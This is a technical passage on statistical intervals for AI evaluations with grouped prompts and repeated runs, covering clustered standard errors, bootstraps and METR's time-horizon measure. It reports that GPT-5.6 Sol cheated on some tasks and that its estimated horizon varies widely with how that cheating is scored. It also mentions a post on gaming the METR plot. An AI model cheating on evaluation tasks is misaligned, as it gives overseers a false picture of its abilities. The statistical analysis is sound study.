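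That upper limit still relies on an estimate of ρ that comes almost entirely from one prompt. Evaluators can avoid this by treating each prompt's harmful share as a single score between 0 and 1. The Stringer bound for these 20 scores is 20%.

For its published coding evaluation results, Anthropic ran each of 61 prompts ten times. The usual formula with n = 610 gives a margin of ± 2.4 points, but if ρ were 0.5, the corrected margin would be ± 5.5 points.

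### Miller's clustered standard error

In language model evaluation, the usual correction comes from Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which took clustered standard errors from economics. As Bowyer and colleagues present it, the formula is

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) )

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to be above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ, and the groups can have different sizes. They might be repeated runs of one prompt, paraphrases of one harmful request, or several questions about one passage.

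The ordinary SE² is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, divided by n². The clustered version adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. In the example, the vulnerable prompt produced 20 harmful responses, against an average of one per prompt, so its deviations add up to 19. For each of the other 19 prompts, they add up to −1. The clustered standard error is √(361 + 19)/1,000, or 1.95 percentage points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

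This is nearly the standard error of 20 prompt averages, so an interval based on it has the same weaknesses as any standard interval computed from 20 skewed scores. For example, its margin of error is zero when no response is harmful.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups. They drew an overall success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew each group's rate from a beta distribution centred on it. A parameter d controlled how close the group rates were to the overall rate, with ρ = 1/(1 + d). They drew d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which makes the average ρ about 0.6.

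With few items, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with their nominal coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which did well on independent items, also failed because they ignore the groups. Only a Bayesian interval based on the same model of groups had the right coverage at every sample size. This method draws 10,000 candidate pairs of overall rate and d from the prior, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed group totals, and takes percentiles of the weighted rates.

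As with independent items, the prior matches the simulation, which favours the Bayesian method. The method's coverage stayed close to nominal when Bowyer and colleagues changed the overall rates, but they always drew d from its prior. They therefore did not test how the method performs when evaluators misjudge how alike the items in a group are.

### Resampling groups, or groups and then items

An ordinary bootstrap that resamples the 1,000 responses one by one repeats the mistake of treating them as independent. There are two common alternatives:

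- The *cluster bootstrap* draws groups with replacement and keeps every item in each group it draws.
- The *hierarchical bootstrap* draws groups with replacement, then draws items with replacement within each of those groups.

For the test with one vulnerable prompt, the cluster bootstrap draws 20 prompts at a time. The vulnerable prompt appears at most three times in 98% of resamples, and each appearance adds two percentage points to the rate, so the 95% percentile interval is 0 to 6%. The percentile interval for the refusal test was the same.

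Anglin compared the two methods in a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The average success rate was 90% and ρ was about 0.1. The samples contained 5 to 50 people, with an average of either three or 30 texts per person. The versions below include Anglin's pseudo-count correction, which for grouped data adds one imaginary person with one success and one failure. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the results were:

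| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull, also adjusted for the number of people | 94.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |

The unadjusted Agresti-Coull interval, which ignores the groups, did much worse, covering the true rate only about 65% of the time across all the samples with about 30 texts per person. With three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% and the hierarchical bootstrap's was consistently higher. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for groups of about three, and adjusted formulas or the hierarchical bootstrap for larger groups.

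The job-search company Indeed reached a different conclusion on its engineering blog in July 2026. It simulated a language model that sorts inputs into four categories with 70% accuracy, and ran each input two to five times. With 100 to 400 inputs, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true accuracy 94.8% to 95.8% of the time, and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals contained it 98.7% to 99.3% of the time. At 200 inputs and five runs, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were 31% wider than the cluster bootstrap's.

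#### Two errors that can cancel

Two errors in interval width explain both results. The cluster bootstrap's intervals are too narrow when there are few groups, for the same reasons that the percentile bootstrap's are too narrow with few items. With 20 groups, the cluster bootstrap's intervals are about 9% too narrow.

The hierarchical bootstrap has this error too, but it also counts the variation within groups twice. A group's observed average already includes chance variation from its items, and resampling the items adds that variation again. The extra width is large when groups are small and ρ is low. For a mean, the large-sample variance formulas give the following approximate widths relative to a correct interval:

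| Setting | ρ | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 30 texts each | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 20 people, 3 texts each | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 200 inputs, 5 runs each | 0.025 | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| 20 prompts, 50 responses each | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The hierarchical bootstrap did well with 20 people and 30 texts because the two errors happened to cancel. They don't cancel for 20 prompts with 50 responses each, where both bootstraps give intervals that are too narrow even without skewness, which makes them worse. A safer method is to average the responses to each prompt and apply a small-sample method to the averages. The sample size is then 20, so all the earlier warnings about skewed scores apply.

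Grouping affects the intervals' coverage only if the evaluators sampled groups rather than individual items. When Anglin drew texts at random from the whole population instead of choosing people first, the unadjusted intervals covered the true rate about 95% of the time.

#### How many runs per prompt

Repeated runs are still worthwhile when results vary from run to run. Going from one run to k runs per prompt multiplies the interval's width by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k). For five models on a benchmark, Indeed estimated ρ using the difference in correctness between answers with and without written reasoning. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89. Five runs roughly halved the interval's width at the low end of that range and reduced it by about 3% at the high end. Three to five runs are usually enough to estimate ρ and decide whether more would help.

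How evaluators combine runs can change the estimand. Indeed also tried replacing each input's runs with their most common answer. With five runs per input, intervals from these majority votes almost never contained the accuracy of a single run, because majority voting makes the simulated model more accurate. Majority voting can also understate harm. Most of the 50 responses to the vulnerable prompt were harmless, so a majority vote would give a reported harm rate of 0%.

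### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes a capability measure that involves grouped tasks, repeated attempts and a long tail. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts an agent has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains the calculation. The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. An agent typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the success rates:

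P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is 50%), and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

The fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The effective sample size formula would also give four for this family if ρ = 0.2.

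Outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task are much more alike than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on each of the rest, ρ would be 0.67, and six attempts at one task would give about as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks.

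METR calculates the interval with a three-level hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Draw tasks with replacement within each family.
3. Draw attempts with replacement within each task.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

The interval comes from the spread of the recorded horizons. Small samples make such intervals too narrow. This effect should be slight for the suite as a whole, which has about 80 families, but the longest tasks are a much smaller sample.

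#### Intervals from minutes to years

The first four rows of the table come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) introduced its current suite in January. These estimates predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May and published the estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
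|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 161 |

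For the earlier models, the interval runs from roughly half the estimate to roughly double it. The upper end of the last interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores its cheating. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The bootstrap then treats the remaining tasks as the whole sample, although cheating may have been more common on the tasks the model found hardest. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

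#### Why the upper end runs away

The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. If an agent succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate. If the curve gives a success probability of p₀ at length t₀, the horizon is

h = t₀ × (p₀/(1 − p₀))^(1/β)

Suppose the fitted probability of success at 16 hours is 60%. The horizon is then 31 hours with a slope of 0.6, 62 hours with a slope of 0.3, and about 920 hours with a slope of 0.1. The formula divides by the slope, β, in the exponent, so small differences between nearly flat curves produce very large differences in the horizon. If success does not decline with task length, the curve never crosses 50%.

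The bootstrap produces such flat curves when it leaves out the hard tasks. Suppose only three of 80 families contain long tasks that the agent fails. A resample omits all three with probability (1 − 3/80)⁸⁰, or 4.7%. That is more than the 2.5% of resamples above the interval's upper end, so the upper end comes from resamples with no failures on long tasks. The bootstrap t had an infinite upper limit for the same reason when a severity test had three nonzero grades. The lower end of the time-horizon interval is more stable because many shorter tasks constrain the curve there.

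Adding long tasks narrows the interval directly. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. By May even this was not enough, and METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

Results on very short tasks also affect the horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope much flatter and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures steepened the curve and almost doubled the 80% horizon to more than two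 hours.

#### A few influential tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that success on a few tasks of eight hours or more, through luck or overfitting, can raise a model's horizon. METR's own analysis supports the concern about sensitivity. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7.2.

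Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them, which its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The scores therefore appear legitimate, but the horizon still depends heavily on how many tasks of this kind the suite contains. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and its bootstrap allows for it.

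### Uncertainty that METR's bootstrap leaves out

The bootstrap treats each task's length as known. METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR finds that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which raises the horizons of the most capable models.

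METR estimated the effect of errors in its task lengths by adding more random errors, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data with no errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7.6 hours. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, a simpler check, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

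The bootstrap also refits the same type of curve every time. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family at a time and predicting its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

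METR notes that most of these changes individually leave the estimate inside the published interval. But the ones it explored mostly lower the 50% horizon, so the published estimate may be too high as well as more uncertain than the interval suggests, particularly for models near the limit of the suite.

Resampling one suite also cannot show how the results would change under different rules for choosing tasks. When METR moved to its current suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the estimand changed.

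Separate intervals are also a poor way to compare two models. Both models attempt the same tasks, so a suite with unusually easy long tasks raises both horizons. METR resamples independently for each model, and the two intervals can overlap even when the models clearly differ. Using the same resampled tasks for both models and recording the ratio of their horizons would cancel much of the shared error. An evaluation of two prompting styles did this by resampling each question's paired results together.

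Safety decisions may require reliability much higher than 50%, and the amount of data needed grows quickly as the required reliability rises. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. The scoring error rate would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.
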